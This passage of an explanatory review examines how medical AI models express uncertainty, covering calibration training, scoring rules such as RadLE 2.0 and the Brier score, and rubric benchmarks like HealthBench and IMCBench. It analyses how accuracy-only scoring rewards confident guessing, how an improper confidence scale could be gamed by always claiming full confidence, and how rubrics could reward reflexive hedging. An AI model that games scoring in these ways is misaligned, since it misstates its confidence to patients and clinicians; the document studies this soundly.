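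Phrases have no exact probability, so Wang and colleagues gave each one a range, using a survey in which radiologists had interpreted common phrases. "Consistent with" falls mostly between 90% and 100%, while "may represent" spreads widely around 50%. A report that contains "may represent" therefore counts partly as a 40% prediction, partly as a 50% prediction, and so on. To find how often a condition was present at a given confidence *s*, they took a weighted average:

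observed frequency at *s* = Σ *w*ₙ(*s*) × *y*ₙ / Σ *w*ₙ(*s*)

Here *w*ₙ(*s*) is the weight that the phrase in report *n* gives to *s*, and *y*ₙ is 1 if the CT report confirms the condition and 0 otherwise.

Conditions that radiologists called "possible" were present more often than the word suggests, and those they called "likely" were present less often. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* describes the same overconfidence for "very likely". Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis, which is common, and overconfident about infection, which is harder to identify on an X-ray. They also differed in their wording, with one preferring "may" and another "likely".

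Wang and colleagues then calculated which phrases a radiologist should replace. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), they recommend changing "present" or "likely" to "may" in many cases. Nobody has yet tested whether radiologists can follow such advice.

The CT reports are an imperfect standard because they contain hedges too. The researchers extracted the findings with a small language model, Llama 3 8B, which was less accurate on CT reports than on X-ray reports. Patients who have both scans are probably harder to diagnose than average, so the results may not apply to routine X-rays.

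Wang and colleagues also compared phrases with numerical probabilities in language models, using two sets of general text questions. In all six comparisons, the model was better calibrated when it chose a phrase than when it stated a number. GPT-4o's ECE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was 0.22 with phrases and 0.52 with numbers. Part of the gain may come from converting phrases to probabilities, since the average of a phrase's range is usually less extreme than the 100% a model can state directly. Byun and colleagues found no consistent benefit from phrases on medical images.

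Even a model that is given an accurate probability may describe it badly. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine language models, including GPT-5.4, 100 simulated predictions with known probabilities. The models chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", in settings such as cancer, floods and restaurant recommendations. They usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but they did not always choose a stronger phrase for a higher probability. They did worse when describing how certain the prediction itself was.

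Supplying the exact figures in the prompt did not solve the problem, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words. A hospital with a well-calibrated score could avoid this difficulty by using ordinary software to insert the phrase from a fixed table.

### Training models to state their confidence

Senoglu and colleagues trained two VLMs, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to state better confidence figures in multiple-choice medical VQA. They first had each model answer every training question ten times under four conditions, which combined the real image or a black one with the original wrong options or new ones. The share of right answers in each condition became the target for the model's confidence. The main part of the training penalty is a version of the Brier score:

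Brier loss = Σ *p*(*v*) × (*a* − *v*)²

*a* is the share of the ten answers that were right, *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model outputs confidence *v*, and the sum is over all the confidence levels it could output. If 3 of the 10 answers were right, the penalty is (0.3 − 0.9)², or 0.36, for a confidence of 0.9 and 0.01 for a confidence of 0.4.

Three more penalties are used alongside this one. An anchor penalty pulls confidence towards 0.5 to stop the model from drifting to extremes. An alignment penalty compares the four conditions to make confidence change in line with accuracy. If a black image lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, for example, confidence should fall by 40 points too. The last penalty keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before training. The table shows each measure before and after training.

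| Test questions | MedGemma ECE | MedGemma AUROC | Qwen2-VL ECE | Qwen2-VL AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (same source as the training questions) | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 | 0.381 → 0.136 | 0.567 → 0.884 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 | 0.504 → 0.058 | 0.517 → 0.703 |
| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 | 0.790 → 0.314 | 0.501 → 0.487 |

On questions from the same source as the training set, stated confidence became very good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gain was much smaller on PMC-VQA, so some of it may come from learning which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong. When Senoglu and colleagues left out the alignment penalty, MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA fell by about a fifth, so much of the gain seems to come from comparing the four conditions.

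On MedXpertQA, the models answered only about one question in five correctly. Training greatly reduced their expected calibration error (ECE), while AUROC stayed at chance. The models had learned to express less confidence on hard questions in general, but within this set their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The anchor penalty probably explains why MedGemma's ECE rose slightly on the easiest set. In that model's final settings, the anchor had four times the weight of the Brier loss. With those two penalties alone, the confidence that minimises the loss would be about 0.58 for a question the model gets right nine times in ten. The anchor would therefore help keep the model from overstating its confidence on hard questions, but would make it underconfident on easy ones.

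A single confidence figure suits a multiple-choice answer better than a report with many claims. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained MedGemma-4B to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a chest X-ray report. The model earned a reward for each sentence:

reward = *f* × log(*p*) + (1 − *f*) × log(1 − *p*)

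Here *p* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and *f* is 1 if the radiologist's original report supports the sentence and 0 if it does not. At 90% confidence, a supported sentence scores −0.11 and an unsupported one −2.30. At 50%, both score −0.69. If the model is right half the time about a type of finding, it therefore scores higher on average at 50% confidence (−0.69) than at 90% (−1.20).

Bani-Harouni and colleagues then checked whether sentences with higher confidence were more often right, which is the test a useful hedge has to pass.

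| Sentences kept | Before training: number | Before: supported | After training: number | After: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,131 | 42.5% | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Confidence 6 or more | 6,081 | 42.6% | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| Confidence 8 or more | 5,128 | 44.7% | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| Confidence 10 | 1,379 | 44.7% | 53 | 64.2% |

Before training, sentences to which the model gave a confidence of 10 were barely more accurate than the rest. After training, accuracy rose with each step up in confidence. The figures imply that the original reports supported only about 28% of the sentences with a confidence below 6. A radiologist could check those sentences first.

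The trained model was still too confident in the sentences it scored 10, the top of the scale, as more than a third of them lacked support. Some of these may have been true, because any finding the radiologist left out counted as unsupported. Deleting the doubtful sentences would be a poor solution, since keeping only those scored 10 cut the report's overall quality score from 0.262 to 0.097.

In a separate version, the model gave one confidence figure for the whole report. Three clinicians rated 50 of these reports, and the figure distinguished fully acceptable reports from the others with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.49 before training. This is still too low for the figure to be used to decide which reports a doctor can skip.

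### Learning from radiologists' hedges

In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM using the hedges in radiologists' chest X-ray reports. They matched phrases such as "may" and "cannot exclude" to the image region each one described, and trained the model to list the uncertain regions. Next, they trained it on about 2,000 examples of written reasoning in which a hedged sentence triggers a second look at the relevant region. Finally, they rewarded the model when the region it looked at matched what it wrote next.

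The reports improved on most measures. Accuracy on a standard set of chest findings was 78.7%, up from 76.9% for the best earlier model in the comparison. A version without the second look did much worse.

The evidence that the model looks again at the right times is weaker. By the researchers' standard, 35% of the X-rays needed a second look. Before the final stage of training, the model took a second look at 25.5% of all X-rays and 25.6% of those that needed one, about what random choice would achieve. Afterwards, it took a second look at 51.6% of all X-rays and 64.3% of those that needed one. These figures imply that about 44% of its second looks were necessary, only moderately better than the 35% expected by chance.

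Chen and colleagues describe the model as acting on its own uncertainty, but its training examples came from doubts that radiologists had expressed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues criticise methods that learn from report language for this reason. If a radiologist is certain about a finding that the model often misreads, the model learns to express certainty too. It may also learn radiologists' habit of writing "likely" too readily.

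Even in the paper's main example of success, the model contradicts itself. In its reasoning, it describes a small mass beside the left lung that may be a tumour, although the radiologist's report mentions no mass. After a second look, it writes that the finding is not consistent with a tumour and then that it raises concern about lung cancer. The final report correctly leaves out the mass, but its reader learns nothing about this confusion. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the hedged claims in the final reports were wrong more often than the unhedged ones.

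### How readers respond

A study by Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, examined how readers use a model's advice. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with help from a model. The model was either GPT-5, which was given radiologists' written descriptions of the images and got 76% right, or GPT-4o, which was given the images themselves and got 27% right.

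Readers were more likely to use the model's advice well when its confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82). Greater expertise also helped (odds ratio 2.06). These results do not establish that showing readers a confidence figure improves their decisions, because AuntMinnie does not report whether they saw one. The model may also have been more confident when it was right, which would have made its advice easier to use well.

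Better explanations from the model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79), but also more likely to accept its wrong ones (1.71). In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lung. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with a detailed explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion.

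This matters for hedging because the best answers on the five-level scale also include an explanation. In the invented X-ray case, a careful explanation of why the patch is "probably pneumonia" might persuade a reader even if the diagnosis were wrong, and the word "probably" might do little to prevent that. To test this, researchers would have to show readers the same wrong diagnosis and explanation with and without the hedge.

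Expertise nearly halved the odds that a reader would accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). A patient who asks a chatbot about the same scan lacks that expertise and so depends more on the wording of the answer.

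## Scoring rules that reward guessing or admitting ignorance

Training can partly teach a model to express doubt, but developers have little reason to use such training if it lowers the model's test scores. Most tests of medical image reading compare each answer with a key and give a mark only when the two match, so a model may gain marks by guessing but never by admitting ignorance. The usual remedy is to deduct marks for wrong answers, as RadLE 2.0, the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, does. However, a penalty can be so small that guessing still scores better on average than admitting ignorance, however unsure the model is.

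### Why a guess never loses

The best-known version of this argument is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Part of the paper explains why a model that learns to predict text makes factual errors, especially about facts that appear only once in its training data. The rest covers why confident errors survive the later training that should remove them.

Tests typically give 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chat replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer can still score higher than an admission of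 ignorance.

If a correct answer earns one mark and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right earns *p* marks on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. On a four-option question about an X-ray, even a random choice earns a quarter of a mark on average. If none of the options is right, a guess earns 0, the same as abstaining.

The last premise is that developers who choose training methods and finished models by these scores will tend to keep the versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

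Ranking models by accuracy can favour one that guesses over one that admits ignorance. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without images. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without that instruction had come from abstaining.

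The same paper tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Right minus wrong, no safeguard | Right minus wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
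| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when the scoring deducted a mark for each error, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

The premise about developers has the weakest support. Kalai and colleagues show that companies publish these scores, but not that the scores caused any model to guess more. The scores do create an incentive to guess, but companies can resist it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and lost accuracy by doing so.

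### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L*. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold *t*, the examiner sets that fraction equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

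*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
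| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

If an examiner gives *t* marks for abstaining and none for a wrong answer, the best strategy is the same as when wrong answers lose marks.

Exams for people have long used such penalties, including India's NEET, the entrance exam for medical schools, and earlier versions of the American SAT. But the penalties are often small. Spain's MIR exam, which doctors take to enter specialist training, deducts a third of a mark for a wrong answer. The formula gives a threshold of 25%, the same as the accuracy of random guessing with four options.

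*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on eight of these exams. Their average confidence was between 91% and 99%, and their accuracy was between 62% and 76%. When they stated a confidence below 90%, they were usually right less than half the time. But no rule for abstaining at low confidence raised their marks, because an answer with a 40% chance of being right still gains marks on average. MedGemma-27B was slightly less overconfident than Gemma-3-27B, the general model from the same family, but 2.3 percentage points less accurate. Because the exams gave no marks for better calibration, MedGemma-27B scored about 3 marks per 100 questions lower.

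### RadLE 2.0

In July 2026, the laboratory behind Radiology's Last Exam released a version that scores confidence as well as accuracy. It has 200 cases, four times as many as the first. According to The Decoder, a model must rate its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. When a model is highly confident, a right answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number.

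The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 16 models, with 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly equalled the radiologists on raw accuracy, so it probably scored below Claude Fable 5 because of confident errors. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases over to a human.

The maximum works out at ten points per case. If a confident error loses ten points, a model could get about 760 points by answering all 200 cases with full confidence and being right on 138. It could also get 760 by diagnosing 76 cases correctly and answering "I don't know" to the other 124. A hospital would use these two models very differently, but the main score doesn't distinguish between them. The handover index partly makes up for this by measuring how many cases a model handles alone, how reliable it is on them, and whether it passes on the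 uncertain ones.

The laboratory reports that several models would have scored much better if they had said "I don't know" more often. Open-weight models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

### Claiming more confidence than is justified

The penalty in RadLE 2.0 discourages guesses that are probably wrong. A model that claims full confidence when it is only 30% sure loses four points on average. But the rule may not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately when it is more than 50% sure.

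Suppose that every confidence level works like the top one, so that a right answer earns *c* points and a wrong one loses *c*. The expected score is then:

*pc* − (1 − *p*)*c* = *c*(2*p* − 1)

If *p* is above 0.5, the bracket is positive, and the score rises with *c*. A model that is 55% sure should therefore claim full confidence, just like one that is 99% sure. If *p* is below 0.5, the model should say "I don't know". The middle confidence levels would never be the best choice.

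The Decoder describes equal gains and losses only for high confidence, but whether this problem arises depends on the points for the middle levels. The table compares two invented scales that both give +10 for a correct answer and −10 for a wrong one at the highest confidence level.

| Confidence level | Matching scale: right / wrong | Expected score if 55% sure | Uneven scale: right / wrong | Expected score if 55% sure |
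|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.5 / −2.5 | 0.25 | +4 / −1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | +5 / −5 | 0.50 | +7 / −3 | **2.50** |
| 3 | +7.5 / −7.5 | 0.75 | +9 / −6 | 2.25 |
| 4 | +10 / −10 | **1.00** | +10 / −10 | 1.00 |

On the uneven scale, each step up adds less for a right answer and subtracts more for a wrong one. Level 2 is best for a model that is 40% to 60% sure, level 3 from 60% to 80%, and level 4 only above 80%. If RadLE 2.0 uses a scale like this, its confidence ratings could be informative at every level. If it uses the matching scale, a model tuned for the highest score would never use the middle levels.

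There is no evidence that any of the 16 models exploited the rule this way. The radiologists may not have done so either. People who honestly gave middling ratings would have scored lower than anyone who always claimed full confidence when more than 50% sure.

### Rewarding the true probability

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if people get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The matching scale is improper. The Brier score, which squares the gap between confidence and outcome, is proper. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *c*, its expected Brier score is:

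(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first part depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *c* equals *p*. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating its confidence worsens its expected score.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used this rule to rank 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, without medical images. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and a probability, and ran through the set three times.

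Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini, but made up for most of that difference by judging well when to doubt their answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, which may be true, but the top two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places.

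Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for choosing at random and always stating 25%. A score that poor doesn't always mean a model is miscalibrated. For example, a model that was right 60% of the time and always said 60% would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.24. But a perfectly calibrated model can never score above 0.25, so the worst score, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367, must include some miscalibration.

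A proper scoring rule for confidence also doesn't make a model choose its best answer. On a four-option question, a model could pick an option it was almost sure was wrong, state 2% confidence, and expect a Brier score of about 0.02. Kalai and colleagues similarly object in the 2026 paper that a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Examiners therefore need to report accuracy alongside either measure.

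ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so that models couldn't improve their scores by skipping hard questions. Most refusals on the word questions happened because the models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, not because they were in doubt.

### Telling the model the penalty

A penalty that examiners apply after a model has answered can't affect its answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, as exams for people do. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

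Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models answer only when they are confident enough to justify risking a penalty. They gave ten models text questions from three benchmarks and stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. The penalty ranged up to 100 times the reward for a right answer. When the penalty is 10 times the reward, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and when it is 100 times, only if it is at least 99% sure.

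The models abstained barely more often as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 or more, so it should have abstained on most questions. Its decisions about whether to answer matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. An extra instruction to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

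Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and had software apply the formula to the models' stated confidence. All ten models lost fewer points this way, which suggests that a hospital should leave the decision whether to answer to ordinary software. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have accurate estimates of their uncertainty but fail to act on them, which is too strong a conclusion for these questions. The models' confidence was so inflated that, even with the formula, every model scored below the zero it would have earned by declining every question. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its average confidence was only 51% and the formula made it decline nearly every question.

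The *Nature* paper found that models responded more to a stated rule. The four models it tested abstained more often on SimpleQA as the threshold rose. When the prompt offered half a mark for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 per 100 questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models would again have scored higher by never answering.

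The two experiments used different models and questions, and either difference could explain why only one found a clear response. The wording is a less likely cause because, although Kalai and colleagues described a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty, a small trial with penalties gave similar results. Neither experiment used medical images. VLMs might respond even less, since their stated confidence in the brain MRI audit was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, but nobody has tested this.

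### Objections to scoring abstention

Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that any threshold is arbitrary. They add that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm an error does, but that this is impractical because the harm varies too much between uses. In medicine it varies even between questions about the same image. For example, missing a collapsed lung can kill the patient, while naming the wrong plane of a scan usually does no harm.

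The size of the penalty for wrong answers can decide which model scores higher. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and another gets 60 right, 5 wrong and declines to answer 35. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the first model leads by 60 points to 55. If each loses 3 points, the second leads by 45 to 20. Sometimes the exact penalty hardly matters. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.08.

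Kalai and colleagues suggest testing each model at several stated confidence thresholds. This avoids relying on a single threshold, but it measures how well a model follows a threshold it is given. Patients who upload an X-ray don't say how sure the model should be before it answers. The 2026 paper concedes that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use.

Another objection is that a model can raise its score by declining useful work. A program that answered "I don't know" to every scan would have beaten all four models in the *Nature* paper at the higher penalties. But zero is a fair score for such a program, since a hospital would be no worse off without it, and a negative score is then a useful warning. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a clinical safety benchmark, directly compares models with a policy of passing every patient on. On 900 cases, 20 models scored between 73.5 for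 Claude Opus 5.5 and −116.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, which did worse than that policy. AI models, including some of those in the ranking, wrote the reference answers, so small differences between the scores mean little.

A score of zero for abstaining is too generous if human review is slow or scarce. Every case a model hands over takes up a doctor's time, and a patient without access to a doctor may get no answer at all. An examiner could deduct a small amount for each abstention or, as RadLE 2.0 does, report separately how well a model handles cases alone and how well it hands over the rest.

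The most serious problem for medical images is that these rules allow for only three kinds of answer, which are right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues call this a false trichotomy, because people also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. In the invented knee X-ray case, the hedged reply favoured the wrong reading but warned of a possible fracture. If the key says "fracture" and the examiner marks only the favoured reading, that reply is marked wrong and, with a penalty of 3, loses three marks. The reply that flatly denied any fracture loses the same number, and a model that gave no reading of the knee would score higher than both.

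## When a rubric takes points off for missing doubt

A rubric awards points for several features of an answer, so unlike an answer key, it can give the flat and hedged readings of the knee X-ray different marks. The size of the difference depends on how the criteria are written.

### One wrong answer under three rubrics

HealthBench is a set of more than 5,000 text conversations about health. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, explain how its scoring works. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader model checks each criterion on its own, and the score is:

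score = points earned / total positive points available

If the negative criteria push the total below zero, the answer scores 0.

Suppose a model replies to the patient with the hairline fracture: "There is no fracture. Keep your weight off the leg, and see a doctor this week if it still hurts." A second version adds that this view cannot exclude a hairline fracture. Both versions favour the wrong reading and give the same sensible plan. The simplest rubric below gives 10 points for the right finding and 6 for a suitable plan. Each of the others adds a criterion about doubt.

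| Rubric | Points available | Score without the hedge | Score with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right finding +10, suitable plan +6 | 16 | 6/16 = 0.375 | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| The same, and +4 for stating the image's limits | 20 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| The same, and −8 for false certainty | 20 | −2/20, which becomes 0 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

If a rubric has no criterion for expressing doubt, a hedge earns no points. Adding a criterion worth 4 points lowers the unhedged answer's score from 0.375 to 0.30, because the answer gets the same points out of a larger total. A rubric can therefore penalise missing doubt even if none of its criteria deduct points.

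When scores can't go below 0, a negative criterion can't lower the score of a reply that has earned no points. Suppose two replies misread the image and recommend the wrong plan, but only one states the image's limits. If the rubric deducts 8 points for false certainty and gives none for stating those limits, the unhedged reply totals −8 and the hedged reply totals 0, so both score 0. The deduction makes no difference to the worst answers, where a warning would have helped the patient most.

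The positive criterion, by contrast, can reward needless doubt. If the fracture is obvious and the model reports it plainly with a good plan, it scores 16/20, or 0.80. Adding "this view has limits" would raise the score to 1.00. A developer who trained a model on such a rubric would probably get one that hedged everything, making its hedges useless. Rubric writers can avoid this by including the criterion only where the image is unclear, or by deducting points for doubt about a clear finding.

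The number of points for stating the image's limits also matters. At +4, an answer that misses the finding but states those limits and gives a good plan scores 0.50, well below the 0.80 for a correct answer that doesn't state them. If stating the limits were worth more than the 10 points for the finding, the answer that missed it would score higher.

### ClinEdge has no dimension for doubt

In the introduction to ClinEdge, Sharma and colleagues warn that a plausible wrong plan "is more dangerous than an honest deferral", but their scoring doesn't reflect this. The surgeon rated each free-text answer from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, and the quality score is the weighted average of those ratings.

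| Dimension | Weight | What it covers | How doubt could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | Reading of the image and the diagnosis, including secondary findings and implants | Little, unless the grader credits a diagnosis mentioned only as a possibility |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.30 | The steps from findings to plan, including alternative diagnoses | Naming the right alternatives could help |
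| Thoroughness | 0.15 | All injuries addressed, with further tests and follow-up | Asking for a CT scan could help |
| Clinical relevance | 0.15 | A specific plan that names the procedure and implant | Leaving the operation open could hurt |

A hedge could raise one rating and lower another. Suppose a wrong answer gets 2 for accuracy, 2 for reasoning, 3 for thoroughness and 3 for relevance, for a weighted total of 2.30. A hedged version adds a request for a CT scan before anyone chooses an operation. If this raises thoroughness to 4 and lowers relevance to 2, the total is still 2.30.

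Sharma and colleagues also sorted the surgeon's notes on failed answers into 18 recurring failure modes. Not expressing doubt isn't one of them, although they report that no system expressed any doubt in the cases it failed. One of the 18 is failing to commit to a definite implant or procedure when the patient needs surgery.

That is a reasonable complaint about a vague plan, because a surgeon can't operate on "fixation or replacement, as appropriate". But a plan may also be open for a good reason, such as a fracture line that only a CT scan would show, and the description of the failure mode doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer who worked through the 18 modes would have a reason to make plans more definite but no reason to make them more cautious.

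The separate pass or fail verdict on each free-text answer could reward doubt indirectly, since an answer with a wrong reading of the X-ray might still count as acceptable care if it said a CT scan was necessary. Sharma and colleagues plan to add cases in which the correct response is to abstain or refer the patient on, so a confident answer would fail in at least those cases.

### IMCBench makes doubt a third of the score

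*IMCBench* gives doubt far more weight. Its developers, at Amazon, simulated conversations between patients and AI assistants about 155 photographs of skin lesions, covering 53 conditions. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the patients, who varied in traits such as anxiety, trust and how accurately they described their symptoms. Each patient had an invented medical record and shared the photograph within the first three messages.

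Eight models played the assistant, producing 1,240 conversations. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on safety, accuracy and uncertainty handling. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three ratings.

A model scores higher on the uncertainty scale when it expresses doubt about particular observations, for example by saying that the photograph is too blurred to show the edge of a mole. It also scores higher when it is more confident about what is visible than about the diagnosis.

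The safety scale, by contrast, penalises doubt about the advice. When a lesion needs a specialist or a biopsy, the model must tell the patient so firmly and without conditions. If the lesion could be cancer, "See a doctor if it doesn't improve in two weeks" loses marks. A model can therefore do well on both scales by writing "I can't tell from a photograph whether this is melanoma, so you need to see a dermatologist this week."

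| Model | Overall | Uncertainty handling | Safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (grader) | 3.61 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 3.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.30 | 3.48 | 3.75 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5.2 (grader) | 3.29 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.23 |
| Nova 2 Lite Think | 3.20 | 3.12 | 3.46 | 3.03 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 3.12 | 3.23 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.28 | 3.19 | 2.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.01 | 3.06 | 3.42 | 2.55 |
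| Llama 4 Scout | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.45 | 2.49 |

Uncertainty handling makes up a third of the overall score and affects the ranking. If the score used only safety and accuracy, Nova 2 Lite Think would rise from fourth place to second, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would drop from sixth to last. But uncertainty scores differ by at most 0.56 points between models, compared with 0.86 for safety and 0.91 for accuracy, so uncertainty handling has less than a third of the influence on the ranking.

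GPT-5.2 had the best uncertainty score but the second-worst safety score, and 29% of its conversations scored 2 or less for safety. A model can evidently express uncertainty well and still fail to tell a patient with a dangerous lesion to see a doctor.

### Weak points in the uncertainty score

The two grading models took the top two places for uncertainty handling. They may be the best at it, since they were also among the strongest models in the test. They may also give higher scores to their own way of expressing doubt. The published scores combine both graders' ratings, so readers can't check whether either one favoured its own answers. The graders were within one point of each other on 99.2% of conversations, but this is weak reassurance because most uncertainty scores were close to 3, so even careless graders would rarely have differed by more than a point.

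Two clinicians rated 35 conversations for safety and accuracy. They could have settled the question by also rating uncertainty handling, but the researchers left it out because they considered it stylistic rather than a direct clinical decision. That reasoning is hard to accept, because doctors act on expressions of uncertainty.

A language model rewrote the scoring instructions for the other two dimensions over three rounds to bring the graders' scores closer to the clinicians'. The graders' safety scores were then within one point of the clinicians' average in 88.6% of conversations, up from 74.3%. The researchers measured this on the same 35 conversations they had used for the rewriting, so agreement on new ones could be lower. There is no comparison with clinicians for uncertainty handling.

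The scores are also hard to apply to everyday use because every model had instructions not to give a definitive diagnosis and to acknowledge the limits of a remote consultation. Part of the uncertainty score therefore measures how well a model follows these instructions. A patient who uploads a photograph to an ordinary chatbot gives no such instructions, so the chatbot may sound more certain.

In one experiment, models seemed to become more cautious as the evidence got worse. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, varying the quality of the photograph and how well the patient described the problem.

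| Patient's description | Photograph | Accuracy | Uncertainty handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 3.29 | 3.49 |
| Good | Degraded | 2.63 | 3.80 |
| Poor | Good | 2.58 | 3.81 |
| Poor | Degraded | 2.58 | 3.80 |

Uncertainty scores were highest where accuracy was lowest. The researchers conclude that the models compensate for poor inputs by hedging more, which they call appropriate but possibly formulaic. But the scores could also rise without extra hedging, because the scale measures how well the doubt fits the evidence rather than how much doubt there is. A model that always hedged by the same amount would score higher on blurred photographs because its usual hedges fit them better. Counting the hedges would show which explanation is right.

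In a separate test on four models, removing the photograph lowered the uncertainty score by an average of 0.08 points. The effect is small, but it goes against the idea that models handle uncertainty better whenever they have less information.

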